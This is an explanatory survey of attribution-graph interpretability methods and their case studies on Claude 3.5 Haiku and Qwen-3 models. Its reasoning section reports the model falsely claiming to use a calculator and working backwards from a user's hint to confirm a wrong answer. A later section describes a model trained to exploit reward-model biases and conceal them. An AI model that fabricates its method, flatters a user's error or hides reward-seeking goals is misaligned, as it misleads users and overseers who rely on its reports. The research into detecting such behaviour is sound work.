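Every edge is a direct linear effect. For a source feature $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ and a target feature $t$ in layer $\ell_t$, the edge weight is

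$$E_{s \to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(d_s^{\,\ell}\big)^{\mathsf T} J_{\ell}\; e_t$$

where $z_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is its decoder vector for layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ adds up all the linear paths from the source's position at layer $\ell$ to the target's position at layer $\ell_t$. At each layer, a path either stays in the residual stream or goes through an attention head. Staying in the stream leaves the vector as it is, and going through a head multiplies it by the head's OV matrix and the frozen attention weight. The frozen normalization factors enter as constants.

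In effect, this is Dunefsky and colleagues' formula, extended to features with several decoder vectors and to paths through any number of heads. For an edge from an embedding or error node, the node's own vector replaces the activation and decoder vectors. For an edge to an output node, the vector the model uses to score that token replaces $e_t$. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) subtract the average of these vectors over the vocabulary, so that an edge measures how much a source raises one token's score relative to the average token's.

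There are too many paths to list one by one, so researchers use a backward pass. They place $e_t$ at the target's input and run the pass back through the model, blocking it at every nonlinear part. This gives a vector at each earlier layer and position. The edge weight is the dot product of that vector with what the source wrote there, or a sum of such products if the source writes to several layers. One backward pass gives all the edges into one target, so the compute needed for a graph grows in proportion to the number of active features.

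A feature's incoming edges add up to its pre-activation, although some of that input may come from error nodes.

Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the method on the 18-layer model with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads from features for the word to features that promote its first letter in the right position in the acronym, and then to features that promote "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects which tokens attention heads attend to, an effect the graph leaves out.

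### Measuring influence

Edge weights show direct effects only, but a token may matter mostly through intermediate features. To add up the indirect effects, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total going into its target:

$$A_{ts} = \frac{|E_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{r} |E_{r \to t}|}$$

Each node's inputs now sum to 1. The strength of a longer path is the product of the values along it. The matrix $A$ holds all paths of one step, $A^2$ all paths of two steps, and so on, so the total influence of every node on every other is

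$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series ends after finitely many terms because the graph has no loops.

A small invented graph shows how this works. It loosely follows the Dallas prompt, but its numbers don't come from any model. The graph has embedding nodes for the tokens "Dallas" and "capital", two feature nodes labelled "Texas" and "say a capital", one error node, and one output node, "Austin".

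| Source | Target | Edge weight | Share of target's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas (token) | "Texas" | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| error | "Texas" | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| capital (token) | "say a capital" | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| "Texas" | "Austin" | 2.4 | 0.60 |
| "say a capital" | "Austin" | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| Dallas (token) | "Austin" | 0.4 | 0.10 |

Dallas reaches "Austin" directly, with strength 0.10, and through "Texas", with strength 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45, so its total influence is 0.55. The influence of capital is 1.00 × 0.30 = 0.30, and that of the error node is 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15. The three influences add up to 1 because every path to "Austin" starts at a token or an error node. Dallas is the most influential token, even though its direct edge is the weakest of the three into "Austin".

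Because influence uses absolute values, a feature that strongly lowers the score of "Austin" would rank as high as one that raises it by the same amount. If a graph has several output nodes, a node's influence is an average over them, weighted by each token's probability.

### Scoring a graph

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much error nodes account for in a graph. One, the replacement score, is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens entirely through features or direct edges. In the invented graph, it is 0.55 + 0.30 = 0.85.

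The completeness score is more lenient. For each node, it takes the share of incoming edges that don't come from error nodes, then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence on the output. In the invented graph, "Texas" has a share of 0.75 and a weight of 0.60, and "say a capital" has a share of 1 and a weight of 0.30. "Austin" has a share of 1 and, as the only output, a weight of 1. The score is

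$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.75 + 0.30 \times 1 + 1 \times 1}{0.60 + 0.30 + 1} \approx 0.92$$

In a deep graph, the two scores can differ widely. If each node on a long path gets a fifth of its input from errors, each step looks 80% complete, but little of the influence that reaches the end of the path comes from the tokens.

Another measure is the average path length from tokens to output, which shows how many steps a reader has to follow. In the invented graph, the average weighted by strength is about 1.9, because most of the influence takes two steps and some takes one.

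The 18-layer model's graphs were better on all of these measures with a CLT than with per-layer transcoders. Both sets had 10 million features in total:

| Measure | CLT | Per-layer transcoders | Example prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 | "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 | "Examiner interviews are available via" |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 | "Examiner interviews are available via" |

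Each row comes from one example prompt, so the differences are not averages. Ameisen and colleagues also compared the methods on 260 passages. Switching from per-layer transcoders to a CLT again improved the scores most, and adding more features helped less and less. They report that with equal training compute, rather than an equal number of features, CLTs were better on some measures and about the same on others.

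Even the better replacement score, 0.61, means that 39% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes, where tracing stops. The two methods have almost equal completeness scores for the same prompt, so comparing completeness alone would have missed most of the difference between them.

### Pruning

Each token position has on the order of a hundred active features, so even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph in two stages. They first rank the nodes by influence on the output and keep the top nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence. They then recalculate influence in the smaller graph and score each edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence. They keep the top edges that together account for 98% of the total score. These settings typically reduce the number of nodes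 about 10-fold and the number of edges about 500-fold. They describe the thresholds as arbitrary, a compromise between keeping the important paths and getting a graph small enough to read.

They published four versions of one graph, for a prompt that the model completes as the acronym "IASG", to show the effect of the node threshold:

| Share of influence kept | Completeness score | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
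| 95% | 0.87 | 236 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 137 |
| 80% (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 27 |

Pruning lowers completeness because the calculation treats pruned nodes as errors. In the invented graph, pruning "say a capital" would turn its share of the influence into error and lower the replacement score from 0.85 to 0.55. Cutting the acronym graph from 236 nodes to 27 makes it much easier to read, but about two fifths of the weighted input then comes from parts that are no longer shown.

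### Labels and supernodes

The remaining features are only numbered, so a person has to work out what each one means. Researchers look at the texts on which a feature is most active, the output tokens it promotes and the features it connects to. Features in early layers often respond to a particular word, and features in late layers often promote one, so both are relatively easy to label. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes began with automatically generated labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

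Human labels can be wrong too. In two-digit addition, researchers can check a label by running every possible problem and seeing when the feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had made many mistakes when they labeled features from text examples alone. For instance, they had labeled one feature as responding to any sum that ends in 5, when it actually responds to adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. They expect such mistakes to be worse for topics such as refusals, where no comparable check exists.

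Many features in a graph also seem to do nearly the same thing. In the acronym example, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, only the word's first letter matters, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore group them into a supernode, a set of related features that they treat as one node. The edge between two supernodes is a weighted average of the edges between their members, with more weight given to members that get most of their input from outside their own group.

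Researchers group features partly because a single feature is often narrower than the concept they have in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. But each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and features in larger CLTs tended to be even narrower. A larger CLT reconstructs the model better, but the researcher has to group more features to recover a concept.

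The grouping is a matter of judgment. When Ameisen and colleagues grouped features for a prompt about Michael Jordan, they included one in his supernode that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. They tried to automate this step by clustering features with similar decoder vectors or similar connections, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another clustering technique to reduce the manual work.

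The published diagrams are therefore simplified versions of the scored graphs. They show selected supernodes from a pruned graph and often leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that indicate a prompt is a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the output these diagrams account for. They use a graph to generate hypotheses, then test them by intervening on the original model.

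### Links that hold across prompts

An attribution graph covers one prompt, while Dunefsky and colleagues had wanted connections that hold on all of them. CLT features do have such connections. The "virtual weight" from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the sum of the source's decoder vectors for the layers in between:

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell}\Big) \cdot e_t$$

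It covers only the path through the residual stream at a single token position, not the paths through attention heads.

In practice, interference makes these weights hard to interpret. Millions of features share one residual stream, so almost every pair has some virtual weight, including pairs that are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes names of games, many had no clear relation to games. They also sampled connections of 1,000 features and checked them against about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together, so those weights don't affect what the model does with ordinary text.

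One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t\, z_s]}{\mathbb{E}[z_t]}\; V_{st}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large body of text. For the games feature, this removed many of the unrelated connections. But the correction can also make a tiny weight look important just because two features often occur together. It also misses inhibition, because a feature that reliably switches another one off is never active at the same time. Ameisen and colleagues regard circuits that hold for all inputs as the long-term goal and say that their graphs, which are valid only locally, fall short of it.

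### The circuit-tracer library

Ameisen and colleagues worked on models that only Anthropic can inspect. In May 2025 the company released circuit-tracer, an open-source library that applies their method to models with public weights. Two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed the library with two of the original researchers as mentors (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). The research group Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, a website where people can make and explore graphs without writing code.

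To use the *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), the user chooses a model, a set of trained transcoders and a prompt. The library selects the most likely next tokens until they cover 95% of the probability or there are ten of them, and computes the graph's edges with one backward pass per node. It then prunes the graph and opens it in an interactive viewer, where the user can label features, group them into supernodes and intervene on them. The library works with both per-layer transcoders and CLTs. Because transcoders are often much larger than the model they describe, it loads their decoder vectors from disk only when needed.

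Hanna and Ameisen used the library on Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They limited each graph to the 7,500 most influential features because larger graphs were hard to fit in memory. Each graph took a few seconds for the smallest model and a minute or two for the largest. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page also lists per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and a CLT for OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS.

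As a demonstration, Hanna and colleagues used a CLT with 2.5 million features to trace the Dallas prompt in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The graph contained "Texas" features between "Dallas" and "Austin", as the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features changed Gemma 2's top answer to "Sacramento".

The library doesn't train transcoders, and Anthropic has not released its own training code. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) provides open-source software for this step. It reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Both are higher than those of the 18-layer model's example graph, but the models and prompts differ, so the scores don't show that the new CLTs are better. Draye and colleagues also tried training a CLT to maximize the replacement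 score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy. Like Ameisen and colleagues, they minimize reconstruction error instead and compute the scores afterwards.

Finding a graph now takes little effort, but Hanna and colleagues note that researchers still label and group features largely by hand. They add that nobody yet knows how to combine the graphs for many prompts into one account of how a model performs a task.

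## What did tracing find inside Claude 3.5 Haiku?

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues published about ten case studies of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In each, they traced a single output token and tested their explanation by suppressing or strengthening supernodes in the original model. They finished labeling and grouping features before measuring the interventions' effects.

Lindsey and colleagues call these cases "undoubtedly a biased sample". They published cases that had worked, on prompts simple enough to keep reconstruction errors manageable. They write that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they found this hard to quantify. Even in the published cases, they believe they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general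 readers, adds that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

A model could complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by using a link between Dallas and Austin memorized from similar sentences in its training data, or by identifying the state first and then the state's capital. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of both in the same forward pass of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

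In the graph, "Dallas" features and, to a lesser extent, features for the word "state" activate a group of "Texas" features. Separately, "capital" features activate a "say a capital" group, which raises the scores of capital cities in general. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups then raise the score of "Austin", both directly and through a group of "say Austin" features. Another edge runs straight from "Dallas" to "say Austin" and looks like the memorized link.

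The labels are simpler than the features they cover. The "capital" group includes several features for the English word and one that responds to phrases for "capital" in Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian. One feature in the "say Austin" group is most active on text about landmarks in central Texas, but the researchers put it there because of the token it promotes.

They then suppressed each group in turn by setting its activations to −2 times their original values. Suppressing "Dallas" switched off the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital". The model still named a state capital, but the wrong one, giving Albany a probability of 34% and Sacramento 33%. When they suppressed "say a capital" instead, the most likely next word was "Texas".

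In a more demanding test, the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with features for other places. To find "California" features, for example, they traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed "Texas" and activated "California". The table shows the results of this swap and four others, and gives the strength of the new features as a multiple of their original activation.

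| Features that replaced "Texas" | Strength | Likeliest next word | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The five swaps are good evidence that the output depends on an intermediate step that represents the state, because each had to produce one particular new answer. Suppressing features is weaker evidence, since it can spoil an answer for many reasons. The swaps don't show how much of the original answer came through the intermediate step and how much through the direct link from Dallas. They also used unnaturally high strengths, especially for the three places that aren't US states. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for those places fit less naturally into the circuit this prompt uses.

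### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The next prompt is a request for a rhyming couplet and includes the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". When the most likely token is chosen at each step, the model completes the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers expected the model to write most of the line without regard to the rhyme, then combine features for the right sound with features for the right meaning at the last word. Anthropic reports that the team had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

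The graph for "rabbit" had an important group of features on the line break after "grab it,", before the second line began. Features for the rhyming sound activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features fed "say rabbit" features several words later, at the end of the second line. They appear to be the ordinary features for those words, not special ones for planning.

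Lindsey and colleagues changed these features at the line break, kept the words "His hunger was like a starving", and looked at the next word:

| Change at the line break | Likeliest last words |
|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress the rhyming sound | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% |
| Suppress the rhyming sound and add an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% |

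They also suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" while adding a "green" feature from another poem. This made "green" a likely last word when done at the line break, but had no effect at any other position.

The planned word also affects the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features on the line break activate features for comparisons, which lead towards phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" before the model reached that point, the model changed the middle of the line to suit a different ending and wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

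The plan looks less settled when the model writes the whole second line. Of 500 lines sampled without intervention, 34% ended in "habit", 34% in "it" and 22% in "rabbit". After the researchers suppressed both candidates and added "green", 73% ended in "green". They also added "rabbit" or "green" features on a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. That rate may be slightly too high, because one published success for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

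These results are evidence of planning in a fairly modest sense. Before starting a line, the model represents words that could end it, and those representations influence both the last word and the words leading up to it. The experiments don't explain how the model chooses among the candidates. They also cover a limited set of poems, and the researchers found features for planned words in about half of them. For the rest, they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned or the CLT lacked the relevant features.

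Other models may handle rhymes differently. *What's the plan?* describes the Haiku study as qualitative and proposes simpler tests that can cover many models. *Where’s the Plan?* found information about the coming rhyme at the line break in all three model families it tested, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on it there.

### Adding 36 and 59

In the graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found separate paths for the rough size of the answer and for its last digit, which meet near the end. They found no sign that the model had memorized the sum or used the method taught in school, adding the last digits and carrying the 1.

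The table shows the two clearest paths, with labels based on all 10,000 problems from 0+0 to 99+99. Another path works at a precision between those two.

| Stage | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Features for a single number | "add something near 57" | "add a number ending in 9" |
| Lookup-table features | "near 36 plus near 60" | "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" |
| Sum features | "the sum is near 92" | "the sum ends in 5" |

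The sum features together activate a feature for sums ending in 95, and the model outputs "95". The rough path's estimate of 92 is off by three, but it still leads to the right answer because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The lookup-table features in the middle row are there because no feature can detect a sum in a single step. Attention copies information about both numbers to the "=" position. There, the first number $a$ and the second number $b$ make separate contributions to a feature's pre-activation $p$:

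$$p(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$$

where $u$ and $v$ can be any functions and $c$ is a constant. It follows that for any four numbers

$$p(x,y) + p(z,w) = p(x,w) + p(z,y)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. Suppose the feature is active whenever $p$ is above a threshold $\theta$, and that it is active for both $x+y$ and $z+w$. The left side is then more than $2\theta$, so at least one of the terms on the right must be more than $\theta$.

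Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for both 1+4 and 2+3. The constraint means it would also be active for at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, whose sums are 4 and 6. A feature that reads the two numbers directly therefore cannot respond to all the pairs with a given sum and to no others, however well the model is trained.

A lookup-table feature avoids the problem by responding to just one combination of properties. Suppose a first number ending in 6 contributes 1, a second number ending in 9 contributes 1, and the threshold is 1.5. The feature is then active only when both conditions hold. Ameisen and colleagues found in the model's weights that later-layer features promoting a number ending in 5 receive input from several lookup-table features, including those for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". In effect, the model has memorized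 the addition table for single digits.

To test whether the paths are separate, the researchers set groups of features to the negative of their original values. Suppressing the features for the last digit of either number shut down the whole last-digit path and left the "near 92" features mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features did the reverse.

The wrong answers are also somewhat informative. With "ends in 6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the 8 is what adding 9 to itself would give. Suppressing "ends in 9" should likewise have led to 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into such patterns. Suppressing the "6 + 9" lookup-table features spread the answer over a range of about five numbers, as one would expect if the model still had a rough estimate of the sum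 but had lost the last digit.

Nikankin and colleagues had earlier studied individual neurons and described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many partial rules that each push towards some range or pattern of answers. Ameisen and colleagues found similar rules among the CLT features. They went further by tracing how rules about the inputs feed into rules about the output.

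Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model to explain how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they traced how it had produced 95 in this version of the prompt, they found the same parallel paths as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe arithmetic by imitating people's written descriptions, but learned to do arithmetic through a separate process that gives it no access to its own method.

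The lookup-table features are also active in text where no sum is written out. The "6 + 9" feature is active in tables of astronomical measurements, in a spreadsheet of costs and in academic references. In one reference, the model has to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the last digits to add are 9 and 6. The model gave 98.6% probability to the remaining digits of 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" feature with a "9 + 9" feature, the likeliest year became 1998, at 67%. They still don't know how the model recognizes that it needs to add to complete a reference.

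### Names the model knows and names it doesn't

Language models sometimes hallucinate, stating made-up information as fact. Lindsey and colleagues studied this by asking which sport Michael Jordan plays, then asking the same about "Michael Batkin", an invented name. In a chat, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Basketball" for Jordan, but for Batkin it apologizes and replies that it can't find a record of him. When the model continues a text outside the chat format, it gives Batkin's sport as pickleball.

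The graphs suggest that the model declines to answer by default and that a familiar name removes this default, which Anthropic calls counter-intuitive. Features that are active in any chat activate a group of "can't answer" features. "Unknown name" features, which also seem to activate by default when a name appears, strengthen this group further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features that represent him activate "known answer" features, which inhibit both groups and allow the model to answer.

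The researchers found this inhibition by comparing two prompts that differ only in the name. The graph for the Jordan prompt alone would not have shown it, because the graph leaves out inactive features, and the "can't answer" features are largely inactive for Jordan.

Interventions mostly supported this account. Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin question reduced the probability of an apology from 99.7% to 9%, and "Chess" became the most likely answer. Activating "can't answer" on the Jordan question made an apology more likely than "Basketball". However, activating "unknown name" on the Jordan question did not make the model decline, even at 20 times the features' usual strength. The other effects needed 5 to 20 times the usual strength. Lindsey and colleagues take this to mean that they have found only part of the mechanism.

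They then used the circuit to explain a hallucination they had not caused. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it said it couldn't name one with confidence.

The difference appears to come from the "known answer" features, which were weakly active for Karpathy and inactive for Batson. Suppressing them strongly enough for Karpathy made the model decline to name a paper, and activating them for Batson made it invent a work called "The Batson Principle". Karpathy's name seems to have been familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, even though the model couldn't recall a paper he wrote.

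This is a plausible cause of hallucination, and the interventions support it for these names. But this is only one natural example, and other hallucinations may arise differently. Ferrando and colleagues had already used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities, and had shown that these features affect whether a model answers. The tracing study adds a proposal for what activates the features and how they affect the answer.

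### The same question in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, to see whether it has a separate mechanism for each language. The three graphs share a core in which features for smallness and for opposites, active in all three languages, lead to features for largeness. Features that track the language of the prompt then help select "large", "grand" or the Chinese word.

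The researchers could separately change the operation, the word it applied to, and the language. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt, the model gave a word for "little" or "tiny" in the language of the question. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" made it answer "cold" in each language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

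The overlap is partial. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to survive pruning in all three graphs. English appears to be the default, since the shared "say large" features often act more directly on English words than on words in other languages. The link from "opposite" to "large" seems to work by changing where attention heads attend, which the graphs do not show.

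The researchers compared the features active on paragraphs and on their translations to see whether languages commonly share features. Overlap was highest in the middle layers, while features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language. According to Anthropic, the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

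### A diagnosis the model doesn't write down

In one prompt, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model has to suggest one more symptom to ask about, and its two most likely answers are visual disturbances and protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that the prompt never mentions.

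The graph nevertheless contains many preeclampsia features. Pregnancy contributes most to activating them, followed by blood pressure. They then activate features for further symptoms. A weaker set of features represents disorders of the bile system, which could also explain the pain. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom that fits the bile disorders.

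This was a textbook case, and the graph for a harder one was less clear. For a man with fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain. The answer would help a doctor distinguish between two possible heart conditions, but the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared the two.

### Written reasoning and the steps behind it

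A model's written reasoning may not match what happens inside the forward passes that produce it. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases in which Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the digit 8 at a crucial step.

One problem requires the square root of 0.64. The model writes 0.8, and the graph contains features for taking a square root and for the square root of 64, so the written step matches the internal one.

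Another prompt requires the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out without a calculator. It writes that it used one, though it had none, and gives −0.8939. The answer looks like a guess, because Lindsey and colleagues found no trace of a calculation in the graph, though they note that their method could have missed one.

The remaining problem asks for five times the same cosine, rounded down, and the user says they worked it out by hand and got 4. The model writes that the cosine is about 0.8, multiplies by 5 and confirms the user's answer. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3. According to the graph, the model got 0.8 by working backwards from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5.

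If this account is right and the number comes from the hint, changing the hint should change the number, which can be tested without access to the model's internals. When the researchers told the model that the answer was 1, 2 or 3, it gave the cosine as 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 respectively. In the square-root problem, the result stayed at 0.8 with all three hints. The test confirms the main claim, but the researchers chose problems where they already suspected what they would find, and they say that an audit would be harder without that suspicion. They also couldn't explain why the model relied on the hint, since that depends on how attention patterns form.

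### Refusals

The graphs suggest that two levels of features lead the model to refuse harmful requests. Features for particular kinds of harm, which are active mostly in ordinary text, feed more general "harmful request" features. These general features are active mainly in chats, and they activate features for refusing. Lindsey and colleagues computed graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when the model refused. These features fall loosely into several groups, so the mechanism is probably more complicated than a single switch.

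CLTs trained only on ordinary text contained very few refusal features. The researchers therefore suggested that the model learns about many separate kinds of harm in its initial training, and that later training as an assistant connects them to a general concept of a harmful request.

### A model with a hidden goal

The last study used a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained by Marks and colleagues. They first trained it on invented documents about the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to, for instance, recipes with chocolate and poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. They then trained the model to act on some of these biases and to conceal them. The model also began to act on biases from the documents that it had not been trained to act on, which suggests a general goal of getting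 high scores from reward models.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features on this model and found one feature for the biases described in the documents. In ordinary text, the feature was active almost only where a passage mentioned the biases. But it was also active on all 100 short questions and statements they presented in chat format, most of which were unrelated to the biases. Without the chat format, it was active on just one of them. The concept had apparently become tied to the model's role as an assistant.

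Suppressing this feature and several related ones reduced the unwanted behaviour. After a one-line poem, the probability of an extra verse about the poem fell from about 48% to about 12%. After a list of law schools, the share of samples advising the user to call the emergency number fell from 42% to 6%, and the share advising the user to vote fell from 56% to 0%.

By contrast, the bias features contributed only weakly when the model recommended chocolate as an ingredient for soup. Most of the influence came from ordinary cooking features, which had become directly linked to chocolate. Marks and colleagues had trained this bias explicitly, and the model seems to have learned to recommend chocolate largely independently of the general goal. Even so, suppressing the bias features changed the top answer from chocolate to vegetables.

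The study shows that tracing can connect a concealed goal to specific behaviour. But the researchers knew what the goal was, and the CLT's training data included the documents that describe it, which made a matching feature easier to learn and to recognize. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the method could find subtler goals that no document describes.

### What recurs across the graphs

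The graphs for almost every prompt showed more than one path to the answer. In the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, for example, one path ran from features about Jordan to "basketball", and another ran from the word "sport" to sports in general.

Much of the computation happened at the final token. At earlier tokens, Lindsey and colleagues often found important features only in the earlier layers, as if attention had then moved the necessary information to the final token, where the rest of the computation took place. Line breaks and punctuation marks often held important information too, as in the rhyming couplet.

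Some features in late layers were active just before a likely word and lowered its score. One of them made "Austin" less likely on the Dallas prompt, much as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the score of the right name. The researchers suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but they don't know why there are so many or why they appear only in late layers.

A large share of the active features did necessary but uninteresting work, which the published diagrams often leave out. Lindsey and colleagues write that their most consistent finding was the complexity behind even simple answers, and that there is "almost always more to the mechanism" than they describe.

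## What have later case studies added, and on which models?

Since March 2025, researchers have traced open models with up to 14 billion parameters and studied one behaviour of Claude 3.5 Haiku in much more depth. Some of this work tests whether the earlier findings hold in other models, and the rest extends tracing to images and to the effects of reasoning training.

### Do small models plan?

Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyme before it writes the line. Hanna and Ameisen used per-layer transcoders to look for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes it both to write that word later (forward planning) and to write a context that suits the word (backward planning). Being able to read a future word from the activations isn't enough. For example, a model completing "The capital of Texas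 is Austin" may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", but it would write "is" in any case, so this isn't backward planning.

Their simplest task requires planning only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", because "accountant" comes next. All five models chose "a" correctly more than 80% of the time, but only the 14-billion-parameter model did as well with "an". The two smallest always wrote "a". Models sometimes made this kind of mistake even when they could work out the coming word. In a similar task with "is" and "are", models below 14 billion parameters could calculate that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

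In the 14-billion-parameter model's graph, features for accounting activate features that promote the word "accountant", which activate features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen wrote a rule to find such planning features automatically. When they set these features to zero, a correct "an" became less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where a model had got it wrong, while boosting random features did not help. Neither zeroing nor boosting the planning features had much effect on "a", which the models tend to write by default.

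Boosting also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they probably have a weaker version of the same mechanism. They have far fewer active planning features when they fail than when they succeed. The two smallest models seldom have any. A Spanish version of the task, with "el" and "la", gave less clear results.

Rhyming couplets require a longer plan. Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete 985 first lines and traced up to 100 successful rhymes per model. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. The larger models' graphs show little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Near its end, features for the approaching line ending make the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, features for candidate words were active before the second line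 began.

They then replaced the rhyming sound at the end of the first line with one from another couplet. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but this didn't make the new rhyme more likely. With the new sound still active, the models found the new rhyme about equally often after the original wording and the changed wording. The rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them, so the intervention may understate what the models do.

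A few of the largest model's graphs contained more local plans, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even at 14 billion parameters. Within the Qwen-3 family, planning clearly increases with size. The difference from Haiku is harder to attribute to size, because the training and the kind of transcoder also differed.

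### Counting characters on a curve

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to estimate how many characters are already on the line, compare that with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. Tokens carry no explicit character counts, so the model has to learn the length of each one. When the researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model reliably predicted the line breaks by the third line.

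The study began with an attribution graph for one prompt, in which the next word, "aluminum", was too long to fit on the line. The graph's features came from a crosscoder with 10 million features, a relative of the CLT that reconstructs the residual stream instead of MLP outputs. Features for the current character count and the line width activate features for the space remaining. Those features and the ones for "aluminum" activate features that predict a line break.

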